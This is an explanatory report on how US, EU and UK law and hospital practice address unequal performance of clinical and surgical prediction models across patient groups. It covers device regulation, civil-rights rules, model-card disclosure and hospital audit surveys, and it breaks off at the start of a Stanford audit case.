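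An intraoperative warning of low blood pressure is clearly a device. The Hypotension Prediction Index analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave, which fails the first condition, and warns of a fall within minutes, which fails the fourth. Its manufacturer obtained FDA authorisation in 2018. The FDA's binding regulation for this class of device requires clinical data from patients who represent those the device is for, and requires the developer to justify any limits in the sample. It does not set a minimum sensitivity for women or any other group, and a representative sample can still include too few minority patients to measure sensitivity for them.

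The third tool is a model that a hospital builds from its own records to flag high-risk patients on the surgical schedule. None of the four conditions depends on who wrote the software, so the hospital must apply the same test. Diagnosis codes and single laboratory results are unlikely to be a problem under the first condition, but a continuous feed from bedside monitors could be, because it may count as a pattern. A red flag with no explanation would fail the fourth condition. The FDA also wants recommendations to be based on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and published studies, and it has not explained how that applies to a relationship found only in one hospital's records.

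The FDA may never review a model that a hospital builds for its own use, even if the model is a device. FDA registration rules exempt licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice, though it is unclear how far this covers a hospital group with hundreds of clinicians. The FDA normally asks about subgroups when a company applies to market a device. A hospital that does not sell its model has no such application to file, so its own subgroup check may be the only one.

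### What the FDA asks about groups

Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k) notification, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nobody measured how the earlier product performs in a particular patient group, such as women, the new one can match its overall performance without anyone learning how either performs in that group, unless the FDA asks for more data.

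The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) announced draft guidance in January 2025 on what the agency would like developers to submit, covering a product from design to use. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) says the guidance applies to both 510(k) notifications and the fuller applications that the riskiest devices need. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists bias, data quality and transparency among the topics the FDA wants developers to address.

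The draft advises developers to test a model on data that represent the intended patients and to report its performance in subgroups, such as by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It also recommends telling users about known gaps and planning how to monitor performance after sale. It does not say how large a gap is acceptable. The developer of the pneumonia model could follow the advice by reporting a sensitivity of 80% in men and 65% in women, and the reviewers would have to judge whether the benefits still outweighed the risks.

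FDA guidance, whether draft or final, is not binding. A developer can use another method that satisfies the law, but ignoring the guidance is likely to bring questions and delay. The agency has also been removing some of its older guidance. It withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). It is still seeking views on how to regulate generative AI, which produces text or images, and published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026 (Reuter, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, 2026).

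### Pulse oximeters

The FDA has gone further with pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin. Its 2013 guidance suggested testing a device on at least ten healthy volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Two people are far too few to estimate a difference of one or two percentage points.

The US Food and Drug Administration warned the public in 2021 that pulse oximeters may be less accurate on dark skin, and held meetings of outside experts in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it published *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft that proposed testing each device on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter from each of the light, medium and dark skin-tone bands. Researchers would grade skin tone against a colour chart and also measure it with an instrument.

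The draft proposed that average error should differ between skin tones by no more than 1.5 percentage points at true saturations above 85%, and by no more than 3.5 points at lower saturations. This is in effect a numerical fairness standard, though it is advice and applies to a measuring device, not a prediction model.

The limit may be too generous. The differences Martin and colleagues found in home oximeters would just about meet it at higher saturations, yet one of those devices missed most low oxygen levels in patients with dark skin. A stricter standard would also limit how often a device misses low oxygen in each skin-tone band.

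The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters covers the evidence that manufacturers submit to the agency. It does not replace the oximeters that hospitals already own or correct the past readings that developers have used to train early-warning models. Developers who use those readings still have to test their models' performance by skin tone or, more often, by recorded ethnicity.

### What a buyer can find out

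Hospitals can see only the summary that the FDA publishes for each device it authorises, not the developer's full submission, and these summaries contain little about patient groups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The documents gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients for only 3.6% of the devices. They did not give the patients' ages for 81.6%, and had no social or economic information for 99.1%.

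Those figures describe who took part in the tests, not how well a device worked in each group. A summary might state that 12% of the patients were Black and still give a single sensitivity for everyone. Companies may have done more subgroup testing than the summaries show, because they can send the FDA results that are never published there. A hospital choosing between two products would have to ask the manufacturers for those results or produce its own.

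Most of these devices analyse medical images, so the figures are weak evidence about surgical models. The figures also predate the 2025 draft. If the draft's advice is having an effect, the summaries of newer devices should contain more subgroup results.

### The European Union

European device law has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) must assess any device in class IIa or above before it is sold. A commercial preoperative calculator could therefore need certification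 in Europe but be exempt from review in the United States.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules about bias. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Most perioperative AI products would qualify. But the Act covers only AI systems, and it is arguable whether a simple regression with fixed weights is one. If it is not, a familiar surgical score could fall outside these rules while a boosted model with the same inputs and the same gaps would be covered.

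Article 10 of the Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place where people will use the system, so a developer who trained a model only on data from American hospitals would have to consider whether the data represent patients in Poland or Portugal. Article 13 requires the system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups.

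A developer can't check a model for ethnic bias without knowing some patients' ethnicity, which European privacy law treats as sensitive. Article 10 of the EU AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with other organisations, record why they were needed, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Developers may still lack the data they need, because hospitals in some countries, including France, do not routinely record ethnicity.

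The notified body that assesses a product under device law would also check it against the AI Act, so developers would not need a separate approval and could keep one set of technical documents. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the link between the two laws, so that the Act's requirements would apply to medical devices only through later measures under device law. If the EU adopts that proposal, the duties on bias will depend on what those measures contain.

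The EU AI Act originally applied its high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay this until 2 August 2028. Under either date, a company selling a surgical model in December 2026 has no duty under Article 10 yet. It must already comply with device law, which requires clinical evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended in its intended patients. A notified body can use that general duty to ask about subgroups, but the law does not specify a comparison between them.

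Hospitals that build their own models have a partial exemption from European device law. They can make a device for their own patients without assessment by a notified body if, among other conditions, no product on the market meets those patients' needs equally well. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. Because no notified body assesses it, such a model would probably also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

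### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *Government response to the report of the equity in medical devices* (2024) explains that ministers set up an independent review after evidence of possible bias in oximeter readings emerged during the covid-19 pandemic. The review, led by the public-health researcher Margaret Whitehead, also covered AI devices and genetic risk scores. It recommended that developers be open about how diverse, complete and accurate their data are, and that everyone from designer to hospital share responsibility for reducing bias. These recommendations created no legal duty.

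In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, set up a wider inquiry, whose 44 recommendations appear in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The foreword expresses the hope that AI will narrow health inequalities and asks people to read every recommendation in that light. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of a device's safety and performance. A large gap between patient groups would then be a product defect, like a faulty alarm.

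Developers can currently register some software in class I, the lowest risk class, on their own declaration and without any outside check. According to HTN, the Commission found that many AI products reach the market this way, which limits understanding of their risks and benefits, and that some may need more oversight. A developer who declares a preoperative score to be class I can sell it without showing anyone how it performs in each ethnic group.

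The Commission's main proposal is to monitor AI devices throughout their working life. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the Commission's recommended staged approvals to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed well. The choice of the first hospitals would matter a lot for fairness, because a trial in a few teaching hospitals could miss the same patients that the training data missed.

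*MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists a proposal to track which version of a model each hospital is using. This would help staff work out whether a new gap between patient groups came from an update or from a change in their patients. The Commission also recommends more regular performance reports, a way for manufacturers to report falling performance, and fines for those that break the law. It wants the public to be able to look up a device's safety information, including adverse incidents.

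Incident reports are a poor way to find unequal performance. If a model misses 20% of pneumonias in men and 35% in women, each missed case in a woman still looks like an ordinary miss. The gap appears only when someone counts flags and outcomes in each group. Performance reports could show it, but only if the MHRA requires figures by group.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Most are not yet rules. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on classification in 2027. The MHRA is also starting a new phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which developers, regulators and healthcare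 organisations test ways of monitoring devices after sale.

The guidance on changes could matter a great deal for fairness, because an update can help some groups more than others. Among American veterans, automatically correcting a pneumonia model's overall calibration helped men more than women. If the MHRA lets developers agree in advance which updates they can make without a new review, it could require them to show that no update makes the model perform worse for any group.

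*Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) reports that the NHS Race and Health Observatory wants firmer rules, and called in September 2026 for racial equity to be built into all NHS AI. The Observatory's report is also advice, but manufacturers in Great Britain already have binding duties under device law. Since June 2025, these have included stricter rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

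### Is there a number to meet?

No regulator in the three jurisdictions sets a numerical fairness standard for prediction models. None requires a minimum sensitivity in each group, a maximum gap or the four-fifths ratio. The duties and the advice divide as follows:

| | Binding in December 2026 | Advice, proposals or rules not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Device law for software that fails the exemption test; representative clinical data for warnings like the Hypotension Prediction Index | Subgroup results in applications for AI devices; limits on differences between skin tones for oximeters |
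| European Union | Clinical evidence of safety and performance in the intended patients | The AI Act's duties to examine data for bias and, where appropriate, describe performance in specific groups |
| United Kingdom | Device law, including monitoring after sale | The equity review; the Commission's 44 recommendations |

Regulators can set numerical limits more easily for an oximeter than for a surgical model. An oximeter measures one quantity, laboratories can compare each reading with a blood sample, and an error of two points means the same thing whoever makes the device. No comparable test can check a model's estimate of an individual patient's risk of pneumonia. Regulators would also have to choose between requiring calibration and requiring equal error rates across patient groups, and no single limit would suit both a model used to assign extra physiotherapy and one used to refuse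 an operation.

Regulators could avoid that choice by requiring publication instead of a pass mark. Every developer would have to publish the number of events, calibration, sensitivity and false-positive rate in each main group, with confidence intervals, for the use named on the label. Hospitals could then apply limits suited to their own decisions, and they would know when a group was too small to judge how well the model works for it. Companies might object to the cost or to showing competitors their weaknesses, but developers who follow the FDA's draft advice will already have most of these figures.

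## What do US civil-rights and health-record rules require of hospitals and software makers?

American civil-rights law applies mainly to the hospital that uses a model, unlike medical-device law, which applies to whoever sells it. The hospital must comply even if the software is exempt from FDA review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Nearly every American hospital receives federal money through Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people. The ban also covers most surgeons in private practice, because in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began to count Medicare's payments for doctors' services as federal funding.

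Separate rules require companies that make electronic health-record software to give hospitals certain information about the predictive tools they supply, including how fair those tools are. This disclosure requirement is about to end.

### The ban and the two duties

One provision of HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), section 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". It has three parts:

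1. A hospital must not discriminate on any of the protected grounds through its use of these tools.
2. It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. Once it has identified such a tool, it must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk that using it leads to discrimination.

The ban took effect on 5 July 2024. HHS gave hospitals another 300 days, until 1 May 2025, to start identifying tools and mitigating the risk.

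The provision covers any tool that supports a clinical decision, automated or not, although some of those who commented on the draft wanted HHS to leave AI out. It applies to neural networks, paper flowcharts and the Apfel score for nausea after an anaesthetic, in which being female is one of four risk factors. It does not cover tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as software for billing, staffing or scheduling. HHS asked whether it should extend the provision, citing research that scheduling tools can lead to rushed care for poorer patients.

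Nearly every surgical risk score uses age, and many use sex, so a hospital that takes seriously its duty to identify tools that use such variables will list almost all of its scores.

### A model that leaves out race

Suppose the hospital's pneumonia model uses age, sex, diagnoses and oximeter readings, but not race. It catches 80% of pneumonias in White patients and 65% in Black patients.

The duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, not its results. HHS decided not to make hospitals look for tools that use only indirect measures of race, because so many variables can indirectly measure it. If the pneumonia model used neither age nor sex, the hospital would not have to identify it, even if it missed many pneumonias in Black patients.

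Since the model uses age and sex, the hospital has to list it and then mitigate the risk of discrimination. Read literally, that duty isn't limited to the inputs that put the model on the list, so it also covers racial discrimination by the model. But HHS's examples suggest a narrower duty, because they concern the input itself. A hospital can stop using the kidney-function equation that adjusts for race, or show a clinical reason to include age. The hospital in this example could argue that justifying the use of age and sex was enough.

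The general ban covers every tool, listed or not. It includes proxy discrimination, which means using another variable in place of a protected characteristic, and HHS advises caution with tools known to use such variables. Choosing a model because it served Black patients worse would clearly break the rule. The gap in the pneumonia model was probably unintended, resulting from something like the oximeter's error on dark skin or a shortage of Black patients in the training data. A complaint might therefore have to rest on the model's unequal effect alone, which lawyers call disparate impact.

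It is unsettled whether Section 1557 allows a complaint that a neutral rule hurts one group more than others. CHLPI (2025), a health-law centre at Harvard, describes *CVS Pharmacy v. Doe*, a case that might have decided the matter. An insurance plan required members to get their medicines by mail order. Patients with HIV argued that this neutral requirement hurt them more than others, because they could no longer talk to a pharmacist and had reason to worry about privacy. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without answering the question.

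A model that includes race faces more scrutiny, even if it works better for minority patients. HHS calls race a "highly suspect" input. Khor and colleagues' model of cancer recurrence, for example, worked better for Hispanic and Black patients when it included race and ethnicity. A hospital using that version would have to list it because of race and be ready to defend it, which would not be required for the version without race.

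A cautious legal department might therefore choose the race-free version without measuring either. The provision does not require that choice, because hospitals may use tools that identify and address health disparities if they do not discriminate in doing so. But a hospital that chose the version that includes race would need a subgroup evaluation to show that patients were better off.

### What counts as a reasonable effort

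HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. In judging whether a hospital has made reasonable efforts to identify its tools, the office may consider:

- the hospital's size and resources, since a large hospital with an IT department and a health-equity officer can do more than a small practice;
- whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended or customised it;
- whether the developer had warned of possible discrimination, or the hospital had found a protected characteristic among the inputs;
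- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools, such as questioning developers, reading journals or reviewing complaints.

If a hospital has reason to believe that a tool uses race, or should know that the tool could discriminate, HHS expects it to check public sources or ask the developer. The hospital does not have to obtain the developer's training data. A heart-surgery unit would find it hard to claim it was unaware of the risk, because HHS named cardiac surgery scores in its 2022 proposal among the tools whose use may discriminate by race, along with the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean. HHS also cited studies of pulse oximeters as an example of published evidence that can alert hospitals to a risk.

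How much mitigation a tool needs depends partly on its inputs. If a tool uses age, showing that age is clinically relevant may be enough, and federal age-discrimination law permits some distinctions by age. HHS also suggested written policies, staff training and monitoring, but required none of them. Under a later HHS letter about AI, hospitals can also choose how they identify risks.

Doctors and hospitals had objected that they could not audit every algorithm or monitor their suppliers, and that the extra work would worsen burnout. Some wanted legal protection for anyone who used a tool as its developer intended, and others wanted manufacturers to be liable. HHS refused both requests. FDA authorisation is no defence either, because an authorised device can still introduce bias once hospitals use it on real patients. HHS also rejected requests that hospitals tell patients which tools they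 use, citing the cost and how often hospitals change the tools.

The provision does not expressly require a hospital to measure a model's performance in each patient group. A hospital could list its tools, write a paragraph on why each one needs age and sex, and reasonably claim to have complied without knowing whether its pneumonia model missed more cases in women. A hospital that had done a sound subgroup evaluation would be in a much better position if it were investigated, because it could show what it had looked for, what it had found and what it had done about it.

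### What the courts left in force, and how HHS enforces it

A federal court in Mississippi struck down part of the 2024 rule on 22 October 2025. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published on 2 June, explains that the court vacated several provisions only so far as they treated discrimination by gender identity as a form of sex discrimination. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the rest of the rule remains in force, so a hospital still has to consider whether a model treats women unfairly.

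HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) withdraws older guidance on the fair distribution of covid-19 vaccines and several letters about religious objections, but not the letter on AI.

The office investigates complaints and can open its own reviews. Like incident reports, complaints are a weak way to find models that treat patient groups unequally, as some commenters warned, because patients seldom know that a model has scored them.

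The office's best-known work on decision tools predates section 92.210. During the covid-19 pandemic, it investigated states' plans for deciding who would get scarce treatment, some of which used flowcharts that could exclude disabled people without considering each person's health. Six states revised their plans. This precedent is close to a surgical use, because a hospital makes the same kind of decision when it allocates its last intensive-care beds by predicted survival.

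More recently, the office has used Section 1557 in a dispute over medical-school admissions rather than software. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had violated Section 1557 and another civil-rights law, Title VI.

### The end of disparate impact under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, the regulations under it also banned practices that had a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. On 23 July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it had removed this part of its own regulations, with immediate effect. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, HHS did so without first inviting public comment.

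The change followed an executive order of April 2025 that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Department of Justice, 2025). The Department changed its own regulations that December.

HHS argues that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the regulations went further than the law. It argues that the regulations also pushed hospitals and universities towards decisions based on race to avoid trouble over statistical disparities. LeadingAge reports that HHS raised constitutional concerns and the cost of compliance as well.

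In the National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, the lawyer Dylan Nicole de Kervor argues that the provisions the Justice Department rescinded let communities challenge barriers that look neutral but do harm. She warns that millions of people lose a vital protection without them.

For clinical models, critics of an intent test have the stronger argument. The gaps in surgical models usually come from causes such as missing data, poor labels and faulty measurements, and a test of intent will miss nearly all of them. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied disadvantaged sicker Black patients without using race, and could have done so without anyone intending it.

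HHS's worry about statistics has some basis, though. A hospital that feared any difference in error rates might set separate thresholds by race when its model was already well calibrated, and so give some patients worse care. But disparate-impact law does not require equal error rates, and a hospital would have had a good case that a well-calibrated model used at a sensible threshold was necessary.

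The change affects patients' ability to sue less than it might seem to, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001, in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. They depended on federal agencies to act for them, and LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims now effectively have no recourse under Title VI. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. A hospital can know about a gap without intending it, but its position would be harder to explain if it had measured a large gap and ignored an inexpensive remedy.

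HHS removed two other provisions that affect how a hospital can address a gap. One required organisations that had discriminated in the past to take steps to overcome the effects. The other allowed them to give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that wanted a lower threshold for Black patients, to make up for years of unequal access, could once have cited the second provision. It now has less legal support, and HHS's director for civil rights, Paula Stannard, has said that the department will not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

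### What this may mean for Section 1557

The July rule changes only the Title VI regulations, as LeadingAge points out. Section 1557 is a separate law, but it takes its protected grounds from four older ones, including race from Title VI. If it also takes Title VI's standard of proof, complaints about race under Section 1557 would need evidence of intent too. However, HHS's 2024 rule cites a 2020 federal appeals court decision that read Section 1557 as borrowing only the protected grounds and the means of enforcement, which means it could have its own standard of proof. Whichever view the courts take, the present administration is unlikely to pursue a hospital over an unintended racial gap.

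Section 92.210 does not mention disparate impact, so hospitals must still identify their tools and mitigate "the risk of discrimination". The scope of the duty to mitigate depends on what "discrimination" covers. If it covers only intentional discrimination, the duty mainly concerns models that use race directly. If it also covers unequal effects, the duty extends to models that do not use race but miss more pneumonias in Black patients.

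Title VI does not cover sex. The best-supported gap in surgical models is that some miss more complications in women. A complaint about that would go through the part of Section 1557 that draws on Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. The July rule does not change that part or resolve the question about disparate impact under it, so a woman's complaint about an unintended gap would still be uncertain for the same reasons as before July.

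### The model card

To judge a commercial tool, a hospital needs to know what data the tool uses and how well it works. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, published a rule called HTI-1 to give hospitals some of that information. ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health-record software. Hospitals that don't use certified software can lose some Medicare income, so the main suppliers take part.

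Under HTI-1, certified software must show its users a set of facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool that the supplier provides with it. People often call the result a model card. ONC's guide for developers, *Decision support interventions* (2024), sets out the regulation. There are 31 source attributes for a predictive tool, and these matter most for fairness:

- the intended patients and use, and the situations in which the developer advises against using the tool;
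- whether the inputs include characteristics such as race, ethnicity, language, sex or date of birth, and how representative the training patients were;
- what the developer did to make the output fair and to reduce bias;
- measures of validity and fairness, both in test data from the same source as the training data and in data from elsewhere;
- how often someone checks validity and fairness after launch, and the results in the hospital's own patients.

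For the pneumonia model, such a card could provide answers to several of the questions in a subgroup evaluation before the hospital examined any records. However, a developer may mark some entries as unavailable, including results from outside data and from the hospital's own patients. The developer must report fairness in its own test data but can choose the measure, so it could report a four-fifths ratio of 0.9 and leave out sensitivity. The rule also covers only tools that the software company supplies, so a model that a hospital builds itself or buys separately from another company may have no card unless someone at the hospital writes one.

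HHS designed the model card to work with section 92.210. When commenters complained that hospitals could not know what was inside a commercial tool, HHS replied that the card would help them find out. Software companies must also publish a summary of how they manage the risks of their predictive tools.

ONC has decided to end the model-card requirement. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 as part of a wider programme of deregulation. ONC's general argument for the rule is that fewer certification requirements will reduce the burden on developers and leave them more time for what hospitals and doctors need. It also expects lower barriers to bring in more companies and give hospitals more choice. ONC wants to focus the certification programme on standard connections for exchanging data between systems.

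More choice is of limited use to a hospital that can't compare the products. FDA summaries rarely describe the patients on whom a developer tested a device, and tools that are exempt from device law have no summary. For an exempt tool supplied with health-record software, the model card rule was the main federal requirement to disclose anything about fairness. A large hospital can demand the same information in its contract and refuse to buy without it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer statisticians, so it loses more without the rule.

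The arguments for the change are that a card could give false reassurance if half its entries were marked unavailable and it used a flattering measure, and that writing it takes staff time. Those are reasons to shorten and standardise the card. About ten figures, with the number of patients and complications behind each, would be more useful than 31 descriptions and not much more work for a developer that had tested its model properly.

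HTI-5 takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The model-card requirement therefore still applies in early December but will end by 1 January. Suppliers may continue to provide the cards voluntarily. A hospital that relies on them should save copies now, because its duties under section 92.210 will continue after suppliers are no longer required to provide the cards.

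### State laws

Patients who have no claim under federal law may have one under state law. Schmidt's *State Law Alternatives for Medicaid Enforcement* gives examples of health-related claims under states' anti-discrimination laws and discusses what advocates should consider before bringing one. These laws differ in whom they protect and in whether a patient has to prove intent, so the same gap in a model's performance between patient groups could support a claim in one state but not in another.

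Some states have also passed laws about AI in health care. SB 1120, a 2024 California law, covers insurers that use AI or other algorithms to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. They must apply the tool fairly and without discrimination, and only a qualified clinician may refuse treatment on medical grounds. The law could protect a patient whose insurer uses software to review a request for a knee replacement, but it does not cover the score her surgeon uses to estimate her risk.

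Texas passed a broader law in 2025, HB 149. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it specifies that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. It also requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. A patient in Texas might therefore learn that a model had scored her, which section 92.210 does not guarantee, but she would still have to prove intent to show a breach of the ban. Legislatures revise these laws often, so a hospital needs to check the current text in each state where it treats patients.

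### Who has to do what in December 2026

| Duty | Who bears it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to discriminate through decision support tools (Section 1557) | Hospitals, doctors and others that receive federal health funding | In force since July 2024, but courts have not settled whether an unequal effect is enough |
| To make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs | The same | In force since May 2025 |
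| To make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from those tools | The same | In force since May 2025 |
| Not to discriminate intentionally by race, colour or national origin (Title VI) | Organisations that receive federal funding | In force |
| To avoid practices with a discriminatory effect by race, colour or national origin (HHS's Title VI regulations) | Organisations that receive HHS funding | HHS ended this duty in July 2026 |
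| To show source attributes for predictive tools (HTI-1) | Makers of certified health-record software, for the tools they supply | In force until 27 December 2026, or 1 January 2027 at the latest |
| To comply with state laws on discrimination and AI | Hospitals, insurers or developers, depending on the law | Varies by state |

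## How do hospitals check models in practice?

No US federal rule expressly requires hospitals to compare a model's performance between patient groups, so hospitals largely decide for themselves whether to do it. Most evidence on what they do comes from a yearly software survey by the American Hospital Association, a trade body.

### What hospitals report

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of hospitals and found that about two-thirds used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the health-policy news outlet Tradeoffs (2025).

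The 44% covers only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey, found that another 29% had checked some or a few. By 2024, 57% of hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of them, 17% had checked some or a few, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked. The share that had checked any models barely changed, from 73% to 74%, so the progress came mainly from hospitals extending their checks to more models.

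Hospitals with more resources are more likely to check their models for bias. The table gives the percentage of hospitals using predictive models that had checked all or most of those models for bias.

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Urban | 47% | 61% |
| Rural | 37% | 50% |
| Critical access (under 25 beds and remote) | 41% | 47% |
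| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |

Independent hospitals made almost no progress in testing models for bias, and the share that tested for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. A hospital system can employ one team to test a model for all its members, an option independent hospitals don't have. But the survey counts checks that used data from the whole system, so a member hospital could answer yes even if nobody had checked how the model performed on its own patients.

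Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong's team also found more local testing at hospitals that built their own models and at those with higher profit margins. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes that hospitals in deprived areas tested less. The patients most likely to be missing from the training data are therefore often treated at hospitals that do less testing.

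These figures probably overstate how thoroughly hospitals check their models. One person, usually the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital, and only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. The survey's example of a bias check was comparing false-positive rates across races, conditions or other factors, so a single comparison on one characteristic could count. Hospitals did not have to report what they found or whether they acted on it. The question also covered only models that appear in the electronic health record or open from it, so a risk calculator that a surgeon opens on a separate web page might not count.

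The 2025 survey also counted tools outside the health record. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI that year and 77% used generative AI. They studied adoption, not testing, so the 2024 figures on bias checks appear to be the latest.

### Committees and the Joint Commission's guidance

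Most hospitals with predictive models put someone in charge of evaluating them. In the 2024 survey, 66% of these hospitals had a committee or task force for the models, 60% held department heads accountable and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters gave the job to more than one of these, and 3% named none of the bodies listed. Shared responsibility brings in more expertise, but the survey did not cover which body could stop a model from being used.

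The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, has described what such a committee should do. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation that clinicians founded and whose members include technology companies. Their guidance later that year, Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, covers clinical and administrative tools. For a model that a hospital buys, the process runs roughly as follows:

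1. The hospital names someone with technical expertise to lead the work. A group supports them, which could include executives, clinicians, safety and compliance staff, and people who represent patients. An existing committee can take this on.
2. Before buying, the group asks the supplier how it tested the tool, how it looked for bias and in which populations. It also asks whether the supplier will test or adjust the tool on patients like the hospital's own.
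3. The hospital checks for bias on local data before launch, alone or with the supplier.
4. After launch it keeps checking, more often for tools that inform clinical decisions than for those that help with paperwork.
5. Staff report biased outputs as they would other safety incidents. The hospital shares them, without being named, with an independent body, and keeps its board informed.

A hospital could follow all five steps and still learn little about its pneumonia model. The guidance does not specify which groups to compare, which measures to use, how large a gap is acceptable, or who can refuse or withdraw a model. It recommends addressing bias only "when possible". For a surgical model, the committee would have to settle these points with the surgeons, anaesthetists and ward staff who would act on the score.

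Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary, because the Joint Commission has not made it a condition of the accreditation hospitals need to bill insurers. They still expect it to matter in court, because judges can use guidance from respected bodies to decide what reasonable care requires. A doctor sued over a model's error could argue that checking the model was the hospital's job. A hospital that could not afford the checks would be in a difficult position, although courts may take its resources into account.

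In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on the guidance. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it reduces bias, but does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A patient at a certified hospital therefore can't assume that anyone has compared the results of a particular surgical score between patient groups.

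The Joint Commission deliberately kept the requirements loose. Its chief digital officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that it had considered prescribing who should sit on the committee, but dropped the idea because staff in some small hospitals fill several roles, with the chief operating officer also repairing the boiler. The loose requirements make the certificate attainable for a rural clinic, but also weaker evidence that a hospital has checked its models thoroughly.

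### An audit at Stanford, hour by hour

Few hospitals have published how much work a fairness check takes. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, recorded the hours they spent on one at Stanford's hospital and clinics. They tested two non-surgical models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Staff could use these estimates to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about what a seriously ill person wants from their care.

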